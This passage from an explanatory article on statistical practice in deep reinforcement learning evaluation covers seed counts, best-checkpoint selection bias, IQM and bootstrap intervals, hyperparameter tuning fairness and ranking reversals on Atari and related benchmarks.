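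The study paired its seeds, but pairing barely helped. Across seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, so the difference between independent runs would have a variance of about 0.0143. The observed variance was 0.0134, which implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between paired scores. The runs used a laptop processor, on which repeating a seed reproduced the weights exactly, so rounding errors on graphics processors are not the only obstacle to pairing. Another obstacle is that two networks of different shapes start with different weights even when the seed is the same.

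Claims about new maps require testing on more maps rather than running more seeds. With 64 maps, differences in difficulty between the maps alone leave an uncertainty of more than ±7 points in the MLP's success rate, however many seeds the researcher runs. Estimating the gap between the architectures to within ±5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the fixed maps and 178 if it extends to new ones.

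These numbers apply to one task, one algorithm (A2C) and networks with at most 11,367 weights. The method applies more widely because anyone who saves checkpoints can replay them to find out whether to use the next hour of computing for more seeds, maps or test episodes.

### How many seeds researchers use

Mathieu and colleagues counted the runs in papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning that used MuJoCo, a popular robot simulator. Of 18 papers, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

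The number of seeds used in 2026 papers varies widely, mostly with how much compute a run needs. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents on problems such as a 5 × 5 grid. They ran every variant on the same 50 seeds and calculated the differences between variants seed by seed. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used between 8 and 24 seeds, and only 8 for its pilot with a deep network.

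*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must avoid unsafe behaviour, tested how the number of seeds affects comparisons. With 3 seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear. Averaged over tasks, the interval was about 90% wide with 2 seeds, 40% with 3 and 22% with 5. The paper concludes that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks. More seeds can still help when the differences between methods are small, since an interval 22% wide can't separate methods that differ by 10%, and going from 5 to 20 seeds should roughly halve the interval.

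Small samples can also look more precise than they are. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. The main results use 10 seeds, which gives intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

Agents built on language models usually get far fewer runs. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) trained a language model to answer research questions by splitting them into sub-tasks. It used three seeds for the main comparison and one for each variant with a component removed or a setting changed. More runs are possible in some cases, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used up to 32 paired training seeds for language models. It also counts the training seed as the unit of evidence, since 200 test questions are not 200 independent runs.

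### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that when one training run takes weeks or months, as with large language models, nobody can repeat it often enough. This is a fair objection to any fixed rule such as "at least 15 seeds". However, one run of each method compares only the two trained models, and the uncertainty about the algorithms remains even when it can't be measured.

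A few runs can be enough if the gap between methods is large compared with the spread between runs. In *DAGent*, the new training method beat the standard one by 3.6, 2.6 and 2.7 points on three benchmarks, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points over three seeds. Welch's test on these published figures gives p-values of about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

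The standard deviation also differs greatly between projects. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 6 seeds if the standard deviation is 1.2 points, as in *DAGent*, but 99 if it is 5 points, as measured in *What Broke & Why*. A team therefore can't reuse another team's seed count without checking its own variance.

The single-seed results in *DAGent* are much weaker evidence. Removing one component of the method lowered its scores on three benchmarks by 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues accept that the smaller differences are within seed noise, and rely instead on the score falling on all three benchmarks. But they trained each model on one benchmark and tested it on all three, so one unlucky training run could have lowered all three scores.

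Teams with large models can repeat the comparison at a smaller scale, where they can do 20 runs, to measure how much results vary across seeds. This assumes that the variance is similar at full scale, which a team can check only with a few full-size runs. Teams can also test fewer variants. With 12 runs, they can compare two versions using six seeds each, enough for a t-test to reliably detect a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. With four versions, each gets only three seeds, and the gap must be at least about three standard deviations for reliable detection, before any correction for the six pairwise comparisons.

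## How should runs be scored, summarised and kept comparable?

Even with enough seeds, a comparison can unfairly favour one algorithm because its developers reported the highest point of each learning curve, chose a summary that hides its weak games, or tuned it for longer than its rival.

### Turning a run into one score

A run produces a learning curve, which researchers usually reduce to one of three numbers. The final return is the average return at the end of training. The average return over all of training also rewards fast learning. The best-checkpoint score is the highest point on the curve.

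The final return is the most common choice, but a run can end on a short-lived bad policy. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, reduce this risk by averaging returns over the last 100 training episodes. The policy keeps changing during those episodes, so one bad update has less effect. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, instead run the final checkpoint for 100 test episodes. This measures the last policy precisely, but the score is still unrepresentative of the run if that policy is unusually bad.

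The average over training depends on how researchers measure the length of a run. Patterson and colleagues recommend running agents for a fixed number of steps rather than episodes. Suppose one agent explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode and then plays almost perfectly, while another finds the goal after 100 steps and improves gradually. A plot by episode makes the first agent seem to learn much faster, although it used about 100 times as much data in its first episode.

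### The bias from picking the best

The best-checkpoint score is too high on average, for the same reason that the highest action value in Q-learning is. Suppose $n$ checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The highest score is below $x$ only if all $n$ scores are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The average highest score, in standard deviations above the true mean, is therefore

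$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

| Number of equally good scores | Average height of the highest above the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If ten checkpoints all have a true mean score of 100 points and single episodes have a standard deviation of 50, testing each checkpoint for ten episodes gives a standard error of about 16. The highest of the ten test scores will average about 124.

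A separate evaluation removes this bias:

1. Test every checkpoint on some episodes.
2. Choose the one with the highest average.
3. Play new episodes with the chosen checkpoint and report only their average.

In the example, the new episodes average 100 because the luck that got the checkpoint selected doesn't affect them. If some checkpoints really are better than others, the new average will reflect that too. The selection episodes use data, so they should count towards the training budget, and every algorithm in the comparison should get the same number of them.

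Reporting only the best seeds, as two of the papers listed by Henderson and colleagues did, creates the same bias. If an algorithm's scores are normally distributed across ten seeds, the best seed is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the algorithm's mean, the top three average 1.07 above it and the top five 0.74. Testing the best seed's policy on new episodes can't fix this, because the policy may really be that good and its score would still overstate the algorithm's mean.

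One defence of this practice is that an engineer would train several agents and keep the best one. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reply in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that training ten agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm. It uses ten times the data, and ten training runs count as only one run of it. To measure how well it works, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with new seeds.

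They also found that two published algorithms owed much of their apparent advantage to this kind of selection. CURL's developers reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm called DER the same way, its scores were far above those reported for CURL. SUNRISE's developers took the best of eight hyperparameter settings separately for each game, with three runs per setting. Even if the settings made no difference, picking the best would raise the score by about $1.42/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.8$ standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues imitated the procedure by giving DER a hyperparameter that had no effect, and this accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead.

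### Putting different games on one scale

Researchers usually test an algorithm on many tasks, whose raw scores are not comparable. The usual solution, as in the earlier Double DQN comparison, is a normalised score, in which random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1:

$$x = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

If random play earns 10 points and a human 210, an agent with 110 points has a normalised score of 0.5. These reference scores strongly affect the result. On the Atari game James Bond, two of the agents that Agarwal and colleagues examined had normalised scores above 50. That game alone adds at least 0.9 to each agent's average over 55 games, almost as much as human-level play on all 55 would.

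Scores can also be normalised against references other than a human player. Omi and colleagues, who study learning from recorded data, use the average return of the policy that produced the recordings. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, researchers often divided by PPO's score, which produced a few very large values. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the estimated lowest and highest possible scores for Procgen instead.

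### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose eight runs have the scores 0, 8, 9, 10, 12, 21, 22 and 80. Their mean is 162/8 = 20.25, which is higher than five of the eight scores. The median is 11, halfway between the two middle scores, 10 and 12. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest two and highest two scores and averages the rest, which gives (9 + 10 + 12 + 21)/4 = 13.

Changing a few scores shows how the three summaries react.

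| Scores | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 9, 10, 12, 21, 22, 80 | 20.25 | 11 | 13 |
| 0, 8, 9, 10, 12, 21, 22, 800 | 110.25 | 11 | 13 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 12, 21, 22, 80 | 18.13 | 11 | 10.75 |

One extreme run can dominate the mean, while a third failed run leaves the median unchanged. The interquartile mean (IQM) is less sensitive to the extreme run but still falls when the third run fails.

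On a benchmark with many tasks, researchers usually average the scores on each task and report the median of these averages. The interquartile mean (IQM) instead pools the scores from every run on every task and averages the middle half. With 26 games and ten runs per game, it drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 of the 260 scores.

The median of task averages is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 8 on one game and 100 on another, and scores 0 or 20 with equal probability on a third. The task averages are 8, 10 and 100, so the true median is 10. With one run per game, the median is 8 or 20 with equal probability, so its expected value is 14.

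Agarwal and colleagues measured this bias on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of training on each of 26 games. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by 0.006. They also compared SPR with an artificially improved copy. Using the median, they needed 25 runs per game to confirm a 25% improvement and 100 runs to confirm a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer using the IQM.

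### Intervals from a few runs per task

A stratified bootstrap estimates how much a summary such as the IQM would vary if someone repeated all the runs:

1. For each task, draw $N$ scores at random from its $N$ runs, with replacement, so some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the IQM of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
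4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap works badly on a single task with few runs, as the previous section described, but it works better on a whole benchmark because it draws on all the scores together. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against 200 runs of DER per game. Many intervals for a single game's average were still too narrow with 30 runs, while ten runs were enough for summaries across all 26 games.

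Three runs were too few even for the whole benchmark, partly because resampling $N$ scores understates the variance of an average by a factor of $(N-1)/N$, regardless of the number of tasks. This makes the interval about 18% too narrow with three runs and about 5% too narrow with ten.

Three runs are still common. *MHWA* (2026) tests an agent with three seeds on 14 Atari games and reports an IQM of 0.884, with an interval from 0.736 to 1.031, so the true value could be above or below the human level of 1. On the game Atlantis, the three seeds scored about 3.3 million, 1.1 million and 0.7 million points.

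The interval accounts for random variation between runs but treats the tasks as fixed. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate how an algorithm would do on a different set, the intervals became much wider.

To compare two algorithms, researchers should compute an interval for the difference between them. Requiring that their separate intervals don't overlap is too strict a test. If both estimates have the same standard error, the separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.8.

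### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs with a score above $\tau$. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, it is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[x_{m,n} > \tau\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the eight scores above, the profile is 7/8 at a threshold of 0, 4/8 at 10, 3/8 at 20 and 1/8 at 50. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean, and the curve crosses 0.5 at the median. A single extreme run can move the curve by at most $1/MN$ at any threshold.

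If one algorithm's profile is above another's everywhere, it is better by any of these summaries, but profiles usually cross. On Atari with 200 million frames of training, Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN, which predicts the distribution of returns, had more runs than Rainbow that exceeded twice the human score, but fewer that passed lower thresholds. Which algorithm looks better therefore depends on the kind of performance a summary emphasises.

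The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. To estimate it, researchers compare every run of X with every run of Y on the same task, count ties as half a win, and average over tasks. A value of 50% means that neither tends to win. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 75% corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation. The measure ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm that always wins by 1% gets the same 100% as one that always doubles the other's score.

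### Re-examining published rankings

Agarwal and colleagues retrained five algorithms on Atari 100k, with 100 runs per game and 18,200 runs in total. The algorithms were DER and OTR, which are versions of Rainbow; DrQ, which trains on altered copies of the screen images; and CURL and SPR, which add extra learning tasks. The original publications had used between five and 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs and showed that the published medians were often far from the value expected with the same number of runs.

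They also reanalysed existing runs from three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs per task in the re-examination | Earlier ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, 26 games | 100 | OTR above DER | DER may be better |
| Atari 100k, 26 games | 100 | CURL above DER | DER is better when both are scored in the same way |
| Atari, 200 million frames, 55 games | 3 for M-IQN, 5 for Rainbow | M-IQN above Rainbow on the median | intervals overlap heavily |
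| Atari, 200 million frames, 55 games | 5 | C51 well above DQN | intervals overlap when DQN uses a newer optimiser |
| DeepMind Control, 6 tasks | original authors' runs | each new method above an older one | most don't consistently rank above the methods they claimed to beat |
| Procgen, 16 games | 10 | UCB-DrAC above PLR | UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of beating PLR |

The reversal between CURL and DER has the strongest support, because it comes from 100 runs per game and the different scoring clearly explains it. The overlapping intervals are weaker evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many reported improvements on DeepMind Control were spurious, but overlap only means that the available runs can't confirm them. In their own data, SPR's gain over DER was not statistically significant with five to 15 runs, yet more runs showed that it was real.

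### Does the IQM hide failures and rare successes?

The IQM can hide failures in up to a quarter of runs. In the simplified pendulum example, where 30% of runs score 0 and the rest 800, the middle half of the scores contains one zero for every nine runs at 800. The IQM is therefore 720, although the mean is 560. If only 25% of the runs failed, the IQM would be 800, the same as for an algorithm that never fails.

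The IQM hides rare successes in the same way. An algorithm that solves a hard task in 20% of its runs and otherwise scores 0 has an IQM of 0 on that task. This is a serious problem for exploration research, where an occasional success may be the first sign of progress. On a benchmark with many tasks, the lowest quarter of the scores may come mostly from the hardest games, so an algorithm could improve on those games without changing its IQM.

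In *SUN* (2026), which introduces an exploration method, one version of the method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median. It had collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and the IQM left those runs out. The same method ranked first by every summary. *SUN* defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance, which is fair, but the IQM doesn't show how often the algorithm collapses.

The objection is a good reason not to report the IQM alone. A performance profile shows collapsed runs as a drop at its left end and rare successes as a long tail on the right. Where safety matters, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting worst-case figures and the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The worst quarter of the eight example scores averages 4, compared with an IQM of 13.

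Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as human level, with runs above the target counting as zero. Extremely high scores can't distort it, and failed runs count in full. If every run is below the target, the gap equals the target minus the mean score. On the 200-million-frame benchmark, some newer algorithms ranked higher by IQM than by optimality gap, which suggests they improved at games where agents were already strong and got worse at games where agents scored below human level.

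The ranking can change with the summary, so researchers should choose their main summary before seeing the results. Someone who computes four summaries and reports the most favourable one is again picking the best of several noisy scores.

### Equal tuning, on separate seeds

Hyperparameters can affect scores more than seeds do. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies on recorded data, using ten algorithms and up to 200 hyperparameter settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of these combinations, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Removing outlying settings lowered the figure to 83%. Once an algorithm is well tuned, seeds matter about as much as hyperparameters, since the two kinds of variation were about equal among the best quarter of settings.

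Tuning also changed rankings. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ once both had been tuned. For continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in scores came from the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

Tuning creates its own selection bias. If all settings of an algorithm are equally good and a researcher tries each one with five seeds, the best of ten settings will appear about $1.54/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.7$ standard deviations too good, and the best of 100 about 1.1. A new method with 100 settings would therefore seem to beat an identical baseline with ten settings by about 0.4 standard deviations.

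In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how tuned settings perform on new seeds. In one test, they tuned PPO on the acrobot with a budget of ten full training runs, using two tuning programs. DEHB tries many settings on short runs and continues with the promising ones, while the other program tries settings at random. The scores are penalties, so lower is better.

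| Tuning method | Seeds per setting during tuning | Score on the tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |

DEHB found the best settings on the tuning seeds, but these were more than four times worse on new ones. Random search lost much less, especially with three seeds per setting. Eimer and colleagues point out that comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on new seeds is unfair. They recommend the following procedure for every algorithm in a comparison, including the baselines:

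1. Set aside separate seeds for tuning and testing.
2. Define the hyperparameters and their ranges, and give every algorithm the same tuning budget.
3. Tune on the tuning seeds only.
4. Run the chosen setting on the test seeds and report those scores, along with the seeds and the tuning method.

*Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its tuning seeds separate from its evaluation seeds by starting the tuning seeds at 100,000.

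Rerunning the chosen setting on new seeds removes the bias in its score, but it doesn't prove that the setting is the best one. Patterson and colleagues warn that a narrow interval from 100 test runs can hide the uncertainty of a choice based on ten runs per setting. To show how much the tuned result depends on luck, they suggest resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing the best setting anew each time. The resampled scores are still too high because each is the highest of several noisy averages, so researchers still need new seeds for the final estimate.

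Patterson and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter with six values, an algorithm with two hyperparameters could get three values of one and two of the other, which also gives six combinations. They accept that no exact rule guarantees fairness, because researchers know their own algorithm better than its rivals. In their example, a freely available DQN with settings tuned for other tasks looked much worse than a new method at landing a simulated spacecraft, but improved greatly after retuning. They suggest testing on tasks where the baseline's own developers have already tuned it well, or deliberately giving the new method a disadvantage.

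Using one hyperparameter setting for many tasks avoids tuning it to each task, but the conclusions can then depend on which tasks are used for tuning. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated experiments that tuned on some of six tasks and evaluated on all six. The conclusions varied notably less with three tuning tasks than with two.

### The same implementation

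Two programs that implement the same algorithm can perform very differently. Hundal and colleagues trained PPO on 56 Atari games with five popular implementations, using the same hyperparameters and five runs per game. About half of all runs were better than a human player with three of the implementations, but fewer than 15% were with the other two.

Even the three good implementations differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three differences would be expected by chance, but four of the nine remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Part of the cause was the limit on episode length, which was 108,000 frames in two implementations and higher in the third. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit everywhere, the differences on three games disappeared. On Atlantis, the average score of the implementation with the longer limit fell from about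 2.1 million to 850,000, close to the other two. Hundal and colleagues did not find why the other six games still differed.

They also repeated three experiments from an earlier study of DDPG's hyperparameters, using a different implementation, and two of the three conclusions changed. The earlier study had found one network size clearly better than two others, but in the repetition a smaller network did equally well. They searched the literature and found 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable, some of which used different implementations within one study. Small differences reported in those papers could come from the code, though this doesn't show that the papers are wrong.

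### The same game rules and the same tasks

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much Atari evaluation methods differed. It also introduced sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action and were used by Nagarajan and colleagues. Without sticky actions, an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) follows the advice of Machado and colleagues to repeat the previous action with 25% probability, end an episode only when all lives are lost, and average scores over 100 consecutive training episodes.

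*Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead. It is a bigger problem if one paper uses sticky actions and another doesn't, because part of the gap between their published scores then comes from the different settings. The amount of random play during testing can also differ. DrQ's original code chose 5% of its test actions at random, while the usual setting on Atari was 0.1%, so Agarwal and colleagues tested it with both.

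The choice of tasks can also decide which algorithm wins. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first, by both IQM and optimality gap, in about 25% of the subsets with ten datasets and 15% of those with 20. They also searched the subsets and, for each of three algorithms, found some in which it came clearly first. A team that chooses its tasks after seeing the results could favour one algorithm in the same way, even by accident.

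### The same amount of training data

Rankings can also change with the amount of training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained DQN and several of its successors on Atari both for 200 million frames and for the 100,000 steps of Atari 100k. Each step covers four frames, so the longer training provides 500 times as much data. Research on Atari 100k had mostly compared new methods with versions of Rainbow, which was among the strongest algorithms in long training. Korkmaz argues that researchers had assumed, without testing it, that the best algorithm with plentiful data is also the best with little data.

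The table shows normalised scores on Atari 100k as percentages of human performance. C51 and QR-DQN are distributional algorithms, like IQN. The dueling network, from 2016, estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Double DQN | 9.2 | 31.7 | 3.4 |
| Dueling network | 23.0 | 29.2 | 7.6 |
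| C51 | 9.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| QR-DQN | 8.2 | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 20.5 | 0.9 |

The dueling network has by far the highest median and 20th percentile, although the distributional algorithms were designed later and do well in long training. But Double DQN and C51 have slightly higher means. Korkmaz does not report the IQM, which would help show how broad the dueling network's lead is.

DrQ is built on the dueling network. Its developers reported gains of 82% over DER and 35% over OTR but did not compare it with the dueling network. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over the dueling network at 11%. But the dueling network is 15% better than DrQ when the comparison uses scores from the later re-implementation by Agarwal and colleagues.

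All the baselines in the short runs used the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. This keeps the comparison with DrQ consistent, but those settings may suit the dueling network better than C51 or IQN, so the table doesn't show how the distributional algorithms would rank after equal tuning. Patterson and colleagues leave open whether Atari 100k mainly favours agents that learn aggressively, for example with a high learning rate.

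Korkmaz offers a mathematical reason why rankings can reverse. It uses a known result for agents that estimate values with a linear function of $d$ features. The regret is the total reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, over $K$ episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret in the worst case is

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\;\mathcal{I}\,K$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning $d$ weights, which grows slowly with $K$. The second is the cost of an error that more data can't remove.

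Suppose a large model has $d = 100$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$, and a small one has $d = 25$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.02$. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a regret of 10,100 for the large model and 3,500 for the small one. After 10 million episodes, it gives about 416,000 for the large model and 1,079,000 for the small one. The large model has the lower regret after roughly 700,000 episodes.

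The proof shows that such reversals can happen for linear models on specially constructed problems, but experiments are needed to find out whether and when two particular deep networks will switch rank. Plotting the IQM against the number of frames, as Agarwal and colleagues do for long training, shows where the curves cross without any extra runs, but the early part of a long run still uses settings chosen for the long run. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, therefore studied which settings remain good choices when the training conditions change. A claim that an algorithm is best with little data should rest on runs tuned for that amount of data.
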